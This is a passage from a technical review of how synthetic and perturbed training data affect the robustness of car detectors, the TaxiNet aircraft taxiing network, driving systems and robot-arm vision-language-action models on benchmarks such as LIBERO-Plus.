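Targeting common failure conditions saved training images. The researchers looked for patterns in their table of failures and found, for example, that three unusual-looking car models appeared especially often. They then restricted the generator to the most common conditions in the table. It found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, three times as many as random sampling. A detector retrained on 250 of the resulting images had a precision of 74.9% on the random counterexamples, compared with 76.3% for one retrained on 750 random counterexamples.

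### Why they used only synthetic images

Dreossi and colleagues used one generator for all of these images so that the training, test and counterexample sets would have the same source.

The original detector had already trained on rendered images with pasted-on cars. If it had trained only on photographs, adding rendered failures might have raised its score on other rendered failures just because it had adapted to the look of pasted-on cars. The improvement must therefore come from what the new images contain, how many there are, or how the test was selected, and not from the images' general style.

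The same choice means the experiment can't show whether the detector got better at finding cars on real roads. The generator has only 35 backgrounds, so each appeared in about 43 of the original training images and again in the tests. A detector that had learned to detect changes to familiar backgrounds would do well on every test. Dreossi and colleagues left photographs to future work and expected to need methods for adapting rendered data to real images.

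### Replacing images instead of adding them

*Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments that avoid the problem of extra data by replacing some training images and keeping the total fixed. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes. A short program might specify two cars, one partly hidden behind the other, and randomise their exact positions and colours, so that researchers can generate as many scenes from it as they like. The researchers rendered their scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and again trained squeezeDet.

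They started with 5,000 images from an existing dataset, whose makers had taken screenshots while the game's AI drove around. Another team had shown that detectors trained on this dataset worked well on real photographs. The researchers replaced 250 of the images, or 5%, with images of overlapping cars generated by a Scenic program. They trained the detector eight times on each version of the training set and tested it on 200 other screenshots and 200 other images of overlapping cars.

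They also ran a version in which both kinds of image came from Scenic. Here the ordinary images showed two cars at any distance from each other, and the researchers replaced up to 30% of them with overlap images. The table gives precision, then recall.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Overlap test |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 72.9% / 37.1% | 62.8% / 65.7% |
| Screenshots, 5% replaced | 73.1% / 37.0% | 68.9% / 67.3% |
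| Two-car scenes only | 96.5% / 95.7% | 94.6% / 82.1% |
| Two-car scenes, 30% replaced | 96.5% / 96.5% | 96.0% / 90.1% |

In both experiments, the detector improved on overlapping cars and did about as well as before on ordinary images. The first experiment's six-point rise in precision is a little uncertain, because scores varied by several points from one training run to the next. In the second experiment, most of the benefit came from the early replacements. Recall on the overlap test rose by 4.8 points with the first 10% of replacements, 2.8 with the next 10% and 0.4 with the last.

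These gains came with the same amount of training data, but the same short program generated the overlap images for both training and testing. The screenshots offer a weak check on how far the gain extends. They already included many overlapping cars, so a detector that had improved on overlaps in general might have scored slightly higher on the ordinary test too, but its precision there stayed at 73%. The improvement may have been specific to the program's scenes, or overlapping cars may have been too small a share of the ordinary test to affect the average.

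Another experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained a detector on 4,000 Scenic images of one to four cars and picked one image in which it mistook a single car for three. They varied that image one feature at a time and found that the detector had trouble with cars close to the camera, especially at certain angles. They then replaced 400 of the training images in three different ways, trained a new detector on each resulting set, and tested each one on 400 images from the original, general programs.

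| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera, at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera, at any angle | 87.4% | 91.6% |

The broadest description of the failure worked best, raising precision by 4.5 points, while copies of the single failed image made the detector worse. The test contained close cars only as often as the general programs produced them, so the replacement images made the training data less like the test. A closer match to the test therefore can't explain the gain. However, the detector missed slightly more cars, and the researchers don't report how much results varied between training runs for this experiment.

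Classical augmentation did worse here than in the earlier study by Dreossi and colleagues, probably because the researchers here altered only one image, while the earlier study altered hundreds of different ones.

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), an extended account of the same experiments, also gives the original detector's precision at noon in sunshine (85.7%) and at midnight in rain (72.8%). It doesn't give these scores for the retrained detectors. They could have shown whether training on close or overlapping cars also helps in conditions that the new images didn't emphasize.

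### TaxiNet: following a runway's centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it is pointing. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) describes TaxiNet as a research prototype for assessing whether learned components are suitable for safety-critical uses.

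Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it in X-Plane, a flight simulator. They used VERIFAI, the toolkit into which Dreossi and colleagues had built both Scenic and the search for counterexamples. A Scenic program chose six parameters for each run:

- distance along the runway (up to 2,000 metres)
- distance from the centreline (up to 8 metres to either side)
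- direction of the aircraft (up to 30 degrees off the centreline)
- time of day (6 am to 6 pm)
- type of cloud (six options)
- amount of rain

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many test runs started further away than that, so the researchers relaxed the rule. In a 30-second run, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end.

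Boeing didn't initially tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they searched for failures without knowing where the training data had gaps. They later learned the training details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The published numbers come from this second round.

In more than 4,000 random runs, the original system met the rule only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers gave the controller the true position and direction instead of the network's estimates, it passed every failed case they reran, so the network was responsible for the failures.

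They found three main patterns. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. On clear afternoons, its performance went up and down from one hour to the next. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the image during those hours. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

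### Retraining TaxiNet

The researchers then trained new networks with the same number of images and the same training settings as before. They drew images for one network at random from the Scenic program and used a Halton sequence for another. For a third, they changed the program so that 50% of the images came from the area around the intersection, 1,200 to 1,600 metres along the runway. Another 35% came from the first 400 metres, which was also a weak spot, and 15% came from the remaining 1,200 metres.

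| Training data | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton (evenly spread) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weak spots over-represented | 86% | 0.5% |

The largest improvement, from 55% to 82%, came from random images. The original and new training sets were the same size, so extra data can't explain it. The new network also performed consistently throughout the day, which suggests it had learned to handle the early mornings and shadows that had caused errors in the original.

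However, the program that generated the training images also generated the test runs. Both had the same mix of hours, clouds and starting positions, on the same simulated runway. Some of the 27 points are probably a coverage gain, because the network now works in conditions where it used to fail. But the experiment can't show how many of those points would remain on another runway or with a real camera. The percentages also don't estimate how often the system would fail in service, because the mix of conditions isn't meant to match real operations. An aircraft in normal use would rarely start 8 metres from the centreline and 30 degrees off course.

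Evenly spread samples made little difference to the pass rate, and chance alone can produce a one-point difference over 4,000 runs. But they reduced the worst failures, in which the aircraft left the runway, from 156 to about 24 in 4,000 runs.

Over-representing the weak spots raised the overall pass rate by another three points. The aircraft tracked the centreline much better near the intersection but worse than the random and Halton versions along the rest of the runway. Only a fifth of test runs start near the intersection, between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, so if the pass rate didn't rise elsewhere, it must have risen by about 15 points there. A test with few runs near the intersection could therefore rank the networks differently.

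Even the best network usually strayed several metres from the centreline at the intersection. More images may not fix this if the markings the network relies on are hidden. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though they noted that TaxiNet was never intended for deployment.

### Random images beat targeted ones

In an appendix, Fremont and colleagues report the comparison missing from the first car experiments. They took the network trained on random images, added 20% more images from one of three sources to its data, and trained it for another 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

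For the first version, they drew more random images from the same program. For the second, they used cross-entropy sampling to learn where the network failed. After about 1,200 simulated runs, this search had put 79% of its probability on starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, and most of the rest between 1,200 and 1,400 metres. For the third, they restricted the general program to the intersection, from 1,350 to 1,550 metres.

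| Extra images | Runs that met the rule |
|---|---|
| None (starting network) | 82% |
| Random | 85% |
| Learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Runway intersection | 73% |

All three versions started from the same network and had the same number of new images and the same amount of extra training. Random images helped, images from the learned failure distribution made no difference overall, and images of the intersection made performance worse. The learned distribution also required 1,200 extra simulated runs.

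After retraining, the network must have started failing well beyond the intersection, in places where it used to succeed. The overall pass rate fell by 9 points, yet only a tenth of test runs start in the 200 metres that the new images covered, and the network was already doing badly there. A developer who tested it only at the intersection would have missed these failures.

This result is good evidence that finding a system's failures and training on them can be worse than collecting more ordinary data. It doesn't show that random data is better in general, partly because the random images came from the program that generated the test runs, so they had the advantage of exactly the same mix of conditions. The ranking might have been different on a test consisting only of intersections.

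The first car experiments had the opposite bias because their test sets consisted of counterexamples, and the detectors trained on counterexamples did best. In both studies, training data that resembled the test set gave better results. Close-car images for the detector and data that over-represented weak spots for TaxiNet are more informative cases, because there targeted data did better on a general test.

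Those weak spots also make the 73% result puzzling. A quarter of the images in that training set came from the stretch between 1,350 and 1,550 metres. The set with extra intersection images had the same share, because 10 of every 100 original images came from that stretch and so did all 20 of the images added to them, making 30 out of 120. Yet the network trained on that set met the rule in 86% of runs.

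The amount of intersection data can't explain this difference. The better network also had extra images from the start of the runway, and it trained from scratch, whereas the other continued from a finished network. Chance may also have contributed, because Fremont and colleagues report only one result for each kind of data, and scores can vary by several points between training runs, as they did for the *Scenic* detectors. The three-point lead of random images over the learned failure distribution is therefore suggestive at best. The 12-point lead over intersection images is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one network on one simulated runway, with no test on a real aircraft.

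Fremont and colleagues found that none of their attempts to add targeted data to an existing training set did better than generating a larger set from scratch.

### Later uses of the tools

Much of the later work with these tools has focused on describing and testing scenarios. Shenoy, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving*, used them to produce labelled driving data with moving traffic. Fremont, Kim and colleagues used Scenic to test Apollo, a self-driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator and on a real track. *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language* (2024) describes how to turn written crash reports from California into Scenic programs that run in CARLA. Because these programs start from real accidents, they depend less on which failures a search finds in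 a simulator.

Newer methods of searching for failures are also designed to avoid a distribution as narrow as the one learned for TaxiNet. Zhao and colleagues, for example, reward variety when searching for robot arm failures.

TaxiNet has become a benchmark for verification methods. *SAVER* (2024) uses it to demonstrate a way of checking how likely a system is to stay within set limits. In that test, the aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline, and random noise disturbs every pixel of its camera images. After taxiing 100 metres, it should be within 1 metre of the centreline at least 90% of the time, but it fails to do so.

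## Image perturbations: whether training on one kind protects against another

The classical augmentation in the Berkeley car experiments altered existing images instead of rendering new scenes. Developers can also add grain to a picture, darken it or overlay it with grey to imitate fog. These alterations, called image perturbations, take almost no work because the correct answer stays the same. For example, a pedestrian stands in the same place in the grainy copy as in the original.

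An image perturbation changes the picture after the camera has taken it, whereas a change to the scene alters what the camera records. If the delivery robot's developers darken an image taken at noon, they get a dim street with noon shadows. If they lower the simulated sun instead, the shadows lengthen and the light comes from another direction. If they move a pedestrian into the robot's path, both the image and the correct action change.

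Image perturbations make it unusually easy to test whether a gain in robustness comes from training data that resembles the test. Researchers can train a network on one kind of noise, test it on another, and know exactly how the two differ.

### Two kinds of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. Two of the distortions were kinds of noise that look much alike to people: uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels black or white.

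Networks trained on a single distortion far outperformed human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and one trained on uniform noise did no better on salt-and-pepper noise. Each scored above 70% on the noise it was trained on, roughly 60 percentage points higher than on the other kind. This gap is far larger than the one in the Berkeley car experiments.

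Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on every distortion in their set except one of the two noises, uniform or salt-and-pepper. Both networks coped well with the eight distortions they had trained on, but got only 11% to 14% right on the noise left out, where guessing would give about 6%. The network that had never trained on uniform noise failed on it even though it had trained on salt-and-pepper noise. Testing on a kind of distortion left out of training directly checks for a coverage gain, and these networks showed hardly any.

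These networks were trained from scratch on about a fifth of the ImageNet photographs. For later networks pretrained on much larger collections, training on one distortion may protect better against others, so the failure may be smaller in current systems.

### Measuring how close training and test images are

Training on one perturbation can also protect against another. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested image classifiers on motion blur, which none of the classifiers had trained on. Those trained on geometric changes, such as shifting the image sideways, did much better than one trained on clean images, but those trained on colour changes did not. The training procedure sometimes laid several altered copies of an image on top of each other, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like a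 blur.

Developers often try to keep a test fair by removing its perturbations from the training data. The blur result shows that this isn't enough, since a perturbation with a different name can produce nearly the same picture. Mintun and colleagues therefore measured how close the training images came to the test images:

1. They took a network that had trained without the perturbations under study. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, f̂(x).
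2. For each alteration t, they calculated how far it moves those numbers on average over 100 images: f(t) = average of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].
3. They drew 100,000 sample alterations from the training procedure, and averaged f over 100 samples of the test corruption to get a single point, f̄.
4. They took the distance from f̄ to the nearest training sample.

They call the result the minimal sample distance:

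MSD = min over training samples a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖.

Suppose two numbers describe each alteration and the test blur lies at (3, 0). If a training procedure produces alterations at (0, 1), (0, 4) and (3, 1), its minimal sample distance is 1, the distance from the third alteration to the blur. The average of the three is (1, 2), about 2.8 units from the blur. Comparing averages would make this procedure look like poor preparation for blur, although one of its alterations is close to it.

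Mintun and colleagues used the nearest sample because of an experiment. They trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels) and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the training data was almost zero. A network can evidently learn to handle a distortion from rare examples, so a small overlap between training and test can produce a large gain.

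They then combined nine basic alterations in every possible way, which gave 512 training procedures, and tested the resulting networks on 15 corruptions from a standard benchmark. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (a value of 1 would mean that the procedures fell in the same order by distance as by error). Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary images that the measure doesn't capture it well.

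The correlation also appeared when the researchers didn't train on altered images. They used the images only to update the averages that a finished network uses to rescale its internal signals. This suggests that part of the benefit of training on altered images is a fairly shallow adjustment to how the images look.

To see how far the gains extended, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from corruptions very different from those in the first. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on it. Some still beat ordinary training, so they had improved general robustness somewhat, but by less than the original benchmark suggested.

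Training on one kind of perturbation therefore also helps against others that look similar, and helps less as they look less alike. If a developer's camera will shake, training on shifted copies of images is still useful because it improves performance on motion blur, but that improvement gives little reason to expect one on fog.

### 32 perturbations on two driver-assistance systems

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, took the question to driving. They collected 38 kinds of perturbation from earlier research and kept 32, mainly dropping those that made the road unrecognizable or the correct steering unclear. They applied each at five intensities to two systems:

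- SegFormer, a network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as road or vehicle. They tested it as a component, on rendered images.
- DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle. They tested it at vehicle level, by letting it drive ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

They scored SegFormer by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The table gives averages over the five intensities for some of the perturbations.

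| Perturbation | SegFormer IoU | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending in another part of the image | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for SegFormer but barely affected the driving, while snow barely affected SegFormer but was among the worst for driving in Udacity. The two systems use different networks for different tasks, so the table can't show how a perception error turns into a driving error. It does show that a perturbation's difficulty depends on the system being tested. Even DAVE-2 had different weaknesses in the two simulators, where it had trained on different images and the cars handled differently.

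### Retraining for weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues next retrained both systems on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather. They concluded that the retraining helped in weather the systems had not encountered.

For SegFormer, they perturbed images from a clear-weather drive that the model hadn't been trained on, then trained it for one more pass through the data. They tested it on another drive, rendered in clear weather and five other conditions. IoU rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain.

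For DAVE-2, they generated two new roads in Udacity and let the network drive them with perturbed camera images. A conventional controller that knew the car's exact position recorded the correct steering and throttle, and DAVE-2 trained on those records. The next table shows how many test roads it failed before and after this training, with the most similar perturbation from the study's list.

| Test condition | Similar perturbation | Failures before | Failures after |
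|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 5 | 3 |
| Fog | Fog | 12 | 6 |
| Snow | Snow | 9 | 3 |
| Rain | None by name | 8 | 3 |
| Dawn | Brightness | 6 | 5 |
| Moonlight | Brightness | 11 | 3 |
| Starlight | Brightness | 11 | 3 |
| Dark and overcast | Brightness | 7 | 2 |

The researchers describe 15 test roads, but nearly all their percentages are consistent with 14 roads. The exception is the 5% success rate they report for the original network in the dark and overcast condition. This is probably a misprint for 50%, or seven failures on 14 roads, which would reduce their largest reported gain from 80 percentage points to about 36.

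Across the seven weather and lighting conditions, failures fell from 64 to 25 in 98 drives. This large improvement doesn't establish protection against unseen kinds of change. The retraining used the perturbation types from the first part of the study, including fog, snow, brightness and contrast, and the researchers don't say they left any out. The fog in the test was new only in that a simulator drew it. The fog perturbation used in training just lowers a finished image's contrast and saturation, so the result shows that training on a crude imitation can help with a more elaborate one.

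Both systems improved greatly in rain, which is the best evidence for broader transfer because the list has no rain perturbation. However, the list does include dotted lines and splattered patches. Nobody measured how closely these resemble streaks and drops of rain, but they may be similar enough to have helped, as shifted copies helped with blur.

The new training data also came from a new drive or new roads, a difference unrelated to the perturbations, and both systems improved even in clear weather. According to the results table, SegFormer's IoU rose by 0.055 in clear weather. It rose by a similar amount, 0.038 to 0.063, in morning light, overcast weather and sunset, so the perturbations may have contributed nothing in those conditions. It rose by 0.155 in fog and 0.265 in rain, and new scenery alone is unlikely to explain those gains.

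DAVE-2's new data could also include examples of how to recover from the network's own mistakes, because the network was driving while the controller recorded the correct commands. Those examples could help in any weather. The study has no comparison in which the network drove the same two roads with unperturbed images, so it cannot separate this benefit from the effect of the perturbations.

With the retrained network, the car also weaved more in seven of the eight conditions. In clear weather, its sideways movement rose from 2.3% to 5.2% of the lane width. This measure covers only completed drives, and the retrained network completed more roads, so some of the increase may come from harder roads.

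### Searching for images that make control worse

The perturbations so far don't depend on the robot's task. Blurring the sky changes many pixels but may not affect steering. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) describes a search for changes that worsen the robot's movements, as measured by its control objective.

In their systems, a network looks at an image and predicts waypoints, the positions the robot should pass through. A conventional controller then plans movements that follow the waypoints at the lowest cost J, which counts both deviation from the path and control effort. A third component, the renderer, is a network that draws an image from a short list of numbers ν. The search changes ν to a new list ν̄ that minimizes

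−J(ν̄) + κ‖ν − ν̄‖².

The first term rewards a high control cost, and the second penalizes moving far from the original scene. A larger κ, which the developer sets, keeps the new scene closer to the original. Every component is differentiable, so the program can calculate which small change to ν would raise the control cost most. Agarwal and Chinchali added the resulting images to the original data and retrained the waypoint network.

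On test conditions outside the original training data, the network trained on targeted images had lower control costs than one trained on ordinary random changes to brightness, contrast and blur. Its costs were 33.6% lower in a simple navigation task, 29.1% lower for a simulated robot arm and 36.2% lower for an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane, a task much like TaxiNet.

How strongly these gains indicate better coverage depends on how the researchers made the tests. In the navigation and arm tasks, the test scenes had larger obstacles placed closer together. The search had learned to move obstacles into the robot's path, so its training scenes differed from the originals in a similar way. These changes altered the scene, and a planning program had to work out a new correct path for each.

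Collision counts from the navigation task show how the benefit varied with the test. Each count is out of 2,200 scenes.

| Training data | Original kind of scene | Larger, closer obstacles | Scenes from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
| With more ordinary scenes | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
| With random image changes | 321 | 489 | 933 |
| With scenes from the search | 334 | 422 | 623 |

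Training on the targeted scenes led to 310 fewer collisions than training on random image changes when the test used the kind of scenes the search produces, and 67 fewer when the test scenes were generated separately. On original scenes, it led to 13 more. Much of the first gain is therefore specific to the search, but the second is evidence of better coverage, at least for crowded scenes. The network trained on targeted scenes also did better than the original network on original scenes, so the hard examples hadn't displaced what it had learned earlier.

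The aircraft test has a more serious problem. The waypoint network had trained only on afternoon images and was tested on night images, but the renderer had trained on images from every condition, including night, because it couldn't have drawn night scenes otherwise. Some of the new training images looked like night, and they appeared near the real night images in a plot of the network's internal features. The other training methods had no access to this information about night conditions. Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge that the renderer had trained on night images and argue that a developer with a good renderer would be in the same position.

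That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means the 36.2% comes from finding useful night images in a generator that already contained them, rather than from preparing a network for a condition that nobody had recorded. The study doesn't include a network trained on random images from the same renderer, which would have shown how much the search itself added.

### Training against the worst pixels

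Adversarial training takes targeting down to single pixels. For each training image, a program looks for the tiny change that most increases the network's error, and the network trains on the changed image. Written as a formula, it looks for network weights θ that minimize

average over i of max over ‖μ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x_i + μ), y_i),

where x_i is an image, y_i its correct answer, μ the change and L the error. The limit ε says how far any pixel may move. At ε = 2, each colour value can shift by two steps on a scale of 256, which people can't see.

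*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect on a real wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognized the person's hand gestures from camera images, and another steered using lidar. The paper tested each network in seven scenarios, such as driving out of a garage or facing direct sunlight.

The camera network misread two gestures after ordinary training, two after protective training with ε = 1, and 18 after protective training with ε = 2. The 18 errors were spread across all scenarios, so training with ε = 2 had made the network worse in general.

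For the lidar network, the researchers used a related method that guarantees the robot will never choose to drive forward when its sensor detects something within 20 centimetres. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios. Networks with three increasingly strict versions of the guarantee completed five, four and none. The two less strict versions failed only while moving forward, in situations close to those the guarantee covers, apparently because they had become too unlikely to advance.

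However, the researchers constructed a lidar reading that made the ordinary network select the command to drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The stricter networks were immune to such readings. Which network is better depends on how often the robot will encounter them, and none of the seven scenarios contained one. Seven scenarios also give only a rough estimate of performance on ordinary readings.

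The following year, the same group tested 456 models, using newer training methods and larger networks. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) again concluded that adversarial training did more harm than good. Their gesture results are less one-sided. The largest network scored 85.9% on new, unaltered images after ordinary training and 88.9% after the most advanced form of adversarial training, while its accuracy under attack rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. The difference on unaltered images is within the variation between training runs, but there is no sign that adversarial training reduced accuracy. A smaller network with ordinary training still did best on unaltered images, at 94.1%, but had almost no resistance to attack.

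A driving experiment tested whether adversarial training, which teaches networks to resist pixel changes, also helps them handle changes in the scene. The networks trained on summer and winter recordings, then drove in a simulator built from real recordings, with 200 runs in those seasons and 200 in autumn or at night. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all the summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Adversarial training made every type of network drive worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially autumn, and ordinary training gave the best driving across all four conditions.

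Autumn leaves and darkness change large parts of an image in a consistent way, which is very different from shifting each pixel's value by a few steps. The noise and blur experiments gave little reason to expect that protection against one kind of change would extend to the other. The driving networks were also small, with at most 7.7 million adjustable parameters. The gesture network that showed no loss of performance had 304 million, and the researchers didn't test a network of that size on the road.

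## Robot arms fine-tuned on the environments where they fail

When an object in front of a robot arm is moved, the gripper usually has to go somewhere else, whereas blurring or darkening the image doesn't change the correct movement. New training data can therefore teach an arm to recognize a scene that looks different, or to make a different movement when the scene requires one. For years, the most popular benchmark for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and instructions into movements, barely tested either skill.

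### What near-perfect scores on LIBERO hid

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects, for instance by putting a black bowl on a plate. *GLaD* (2025) describes it as having 130 tasks, but developers usually test on 40 of them, in four suites of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. They fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, on recorded demonstrations of these tasks and count how often it succeeds. Many models succeed in more than 95% of runs.

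The test tasks are the same as the training tasks. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, explain, the instruction, objects, background and goal are all identical, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to see. They built a harder version of the benchmark that changes one of five things:

- the colour, texture or size of the objects
- the objects' positions
- the wording of the instruction
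- the task itself
- the background and lighting

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open-source model, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. On the Goal suite, moving the objects reduced the success rate of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to 38%. When they moved an object step by step away from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once it was more than 0.2 simulator units away, and π0.5 failed completely beyond about 0.4.

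The models had apparently memorized movements. When the salad dressing was removed, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and tried to grasp the missing bottle. When alphabet soup replaced the dressing, the arm picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

A model can pass some of these tests, and so look robust to new wording and colours, by repeating a movement it memorized in training. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) notes that rewording the instruction or changing an object's appearance usually leaves the required movement unchanged, whereas swapping objects or changing the task requires a new one. *APT* (2026) also points out that replaying a training movement fails on the position and task tests.

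### What LIBERO-Plus recovered by retraining

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, then tried to make one of them more robust. The initial drops were again large. For example, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved, and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

For the final benchmark, they generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that most of the models solved, which left 10,030. They then used the same software, with different settings, to produce training data for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. The table gives its success rate before and after this training.

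| Change | How it was made | Before | After | In the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Moved up to twice as far away, moved around the scene, or turned by 2–10° | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Arm's starting pose | Joint angles shifted at random | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |
| Instruction | Reworded by a language model | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Lighting | New colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |
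| Background | New textures for the room or table | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog or distortion as if through glass | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Object layout | Extra objects added or the target moved | 68.7% | 77.6% | Extra objects only |
| All tests | | 67.9% | 79.5% | |

Fei and colleagues made the training data by replaying the actions from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the runs that still succeeded. This gave them more than 20,000 examples without new demonstrations. But a replay succeeds only if the original movement still works, and the new data included no moved targets or new starting poses.

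Camera tests make up 16% of the benchmark, so their 37.2-point improvement contributes 5.9 points, about half of the overall 11.6-point gain. Retraining eliminated 84% of the failures with moved cameras but only 11% of those with new starting poses. Even that 11% is weak evidence of transfer, because another version of OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on each suite separately, scored 31.9% on the starting-pose tests without the new data.

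The researchers used different textures, extra objects and noise settings for the training and test scenes, but the camera angles differed by only 5 degrees, in a test that moves the camera by up to 75. The camera result is therefore a coverage gain within the range of views the generator produces. This is useful if someone might knock or remount the camera, but it is little evidence that the model can handle other changes. Because every movement in the new data was a replay, the model could have improved by recognizing familiar scenes from more angles and repeating movements it had already learned.

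### Training on one kind of change and testing on the others

*VLA-Retain* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO-Plus to measure how far such gains extend. It trained five models on only the camera data or only the noise data, then tested each on all seven kinds of change. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Camera training: camera tests | Camera training: other six | Noise training: noise tests | Noise training: other six |
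|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | +39.3 | +1.4 | +19.8 | +0.3 |
| π0.5 | +22.0 | −0.3 | +10.2 | −1.3 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | +2.6 | −5.2 | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| NORA-1.5 | +28.7 | −10.1 | +45.3 | −1.0 |
| X-VLA | +69.4 | −4.6 | +32.8 | −2.2 |

Camera training raised success on camera tests by an average of 32 points and lowered it on the other tests by almost 4. Training on either of the two purely visual problems, camera and noise, didn't help much with the other, and four of the five models did worse on noise after camera training. General forgetting explains only part of these losses, since nine of the ten retrained models lost at most 3.8 points on the original LIBERO tasks.

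These results resemble those of Geirhos and colleagues, whose networks learned one kind of noise and failed on another. But Xu and colleagues updated only the part of each model that processes images, so training the whole model might transfer better. They also trained on a mixture of all the LIBERO-Plus training data, which raised overall success more than training on either single kind, but every model still got worse on at least one kind of change.

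Fine-tuning on single changes to a scene also makes a model somewhat more robust to combinations of changes. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus data, which alters one thing at a time, and tested it on scenes with several changes at once. Its robustness score rose by 10.9 points. Fine-tuning on fewer examples made for that particular combination raised the score by 31.8 points. The 10.9-point gain is better evidence of general robustness because the training data came from a different benchmark than the test scenes.

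Newer models have passed the retrained OpenVLA-OFT's 79.5% without training on altered scenes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, π0.5 scored 84.0% after fine-tuning on the standard LIBERO demonstrations alone. This follows the official LIBERO-Plus procedure, which *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes as training on standard LIBERO and testing on LIBERO-Plus without adaptation.

Models with similar total scores can have very different strengths. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model whose strengths are the opposite of the retrained OpenVLA-OFT's. It scores 96.2% with new starting poses but only 60.9% with moved cameras. Developers can also fit a model to the benchmark without training on its scenes. According to *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), the developers of the VLANeXt model tried many designs and chose the one that scored best on LIBERO-Plus.

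### Searching for environments that are hard but not impossible

Q-DEG, a targeted search by Zhao and colleagues, avoids two limits of the LIBERO-Plus training data. It looks for environments where a particular model fails, and it can move the objects, so the training data includes new movements, taken from the model's own successful runs.

Of Q-DEG's 25 numbers, ten are object coordinates (two per object), six set the camera, six set the colours and three set the light. Every change therefore has a physical meaning, and developers can see afterwards which settings cause problems.

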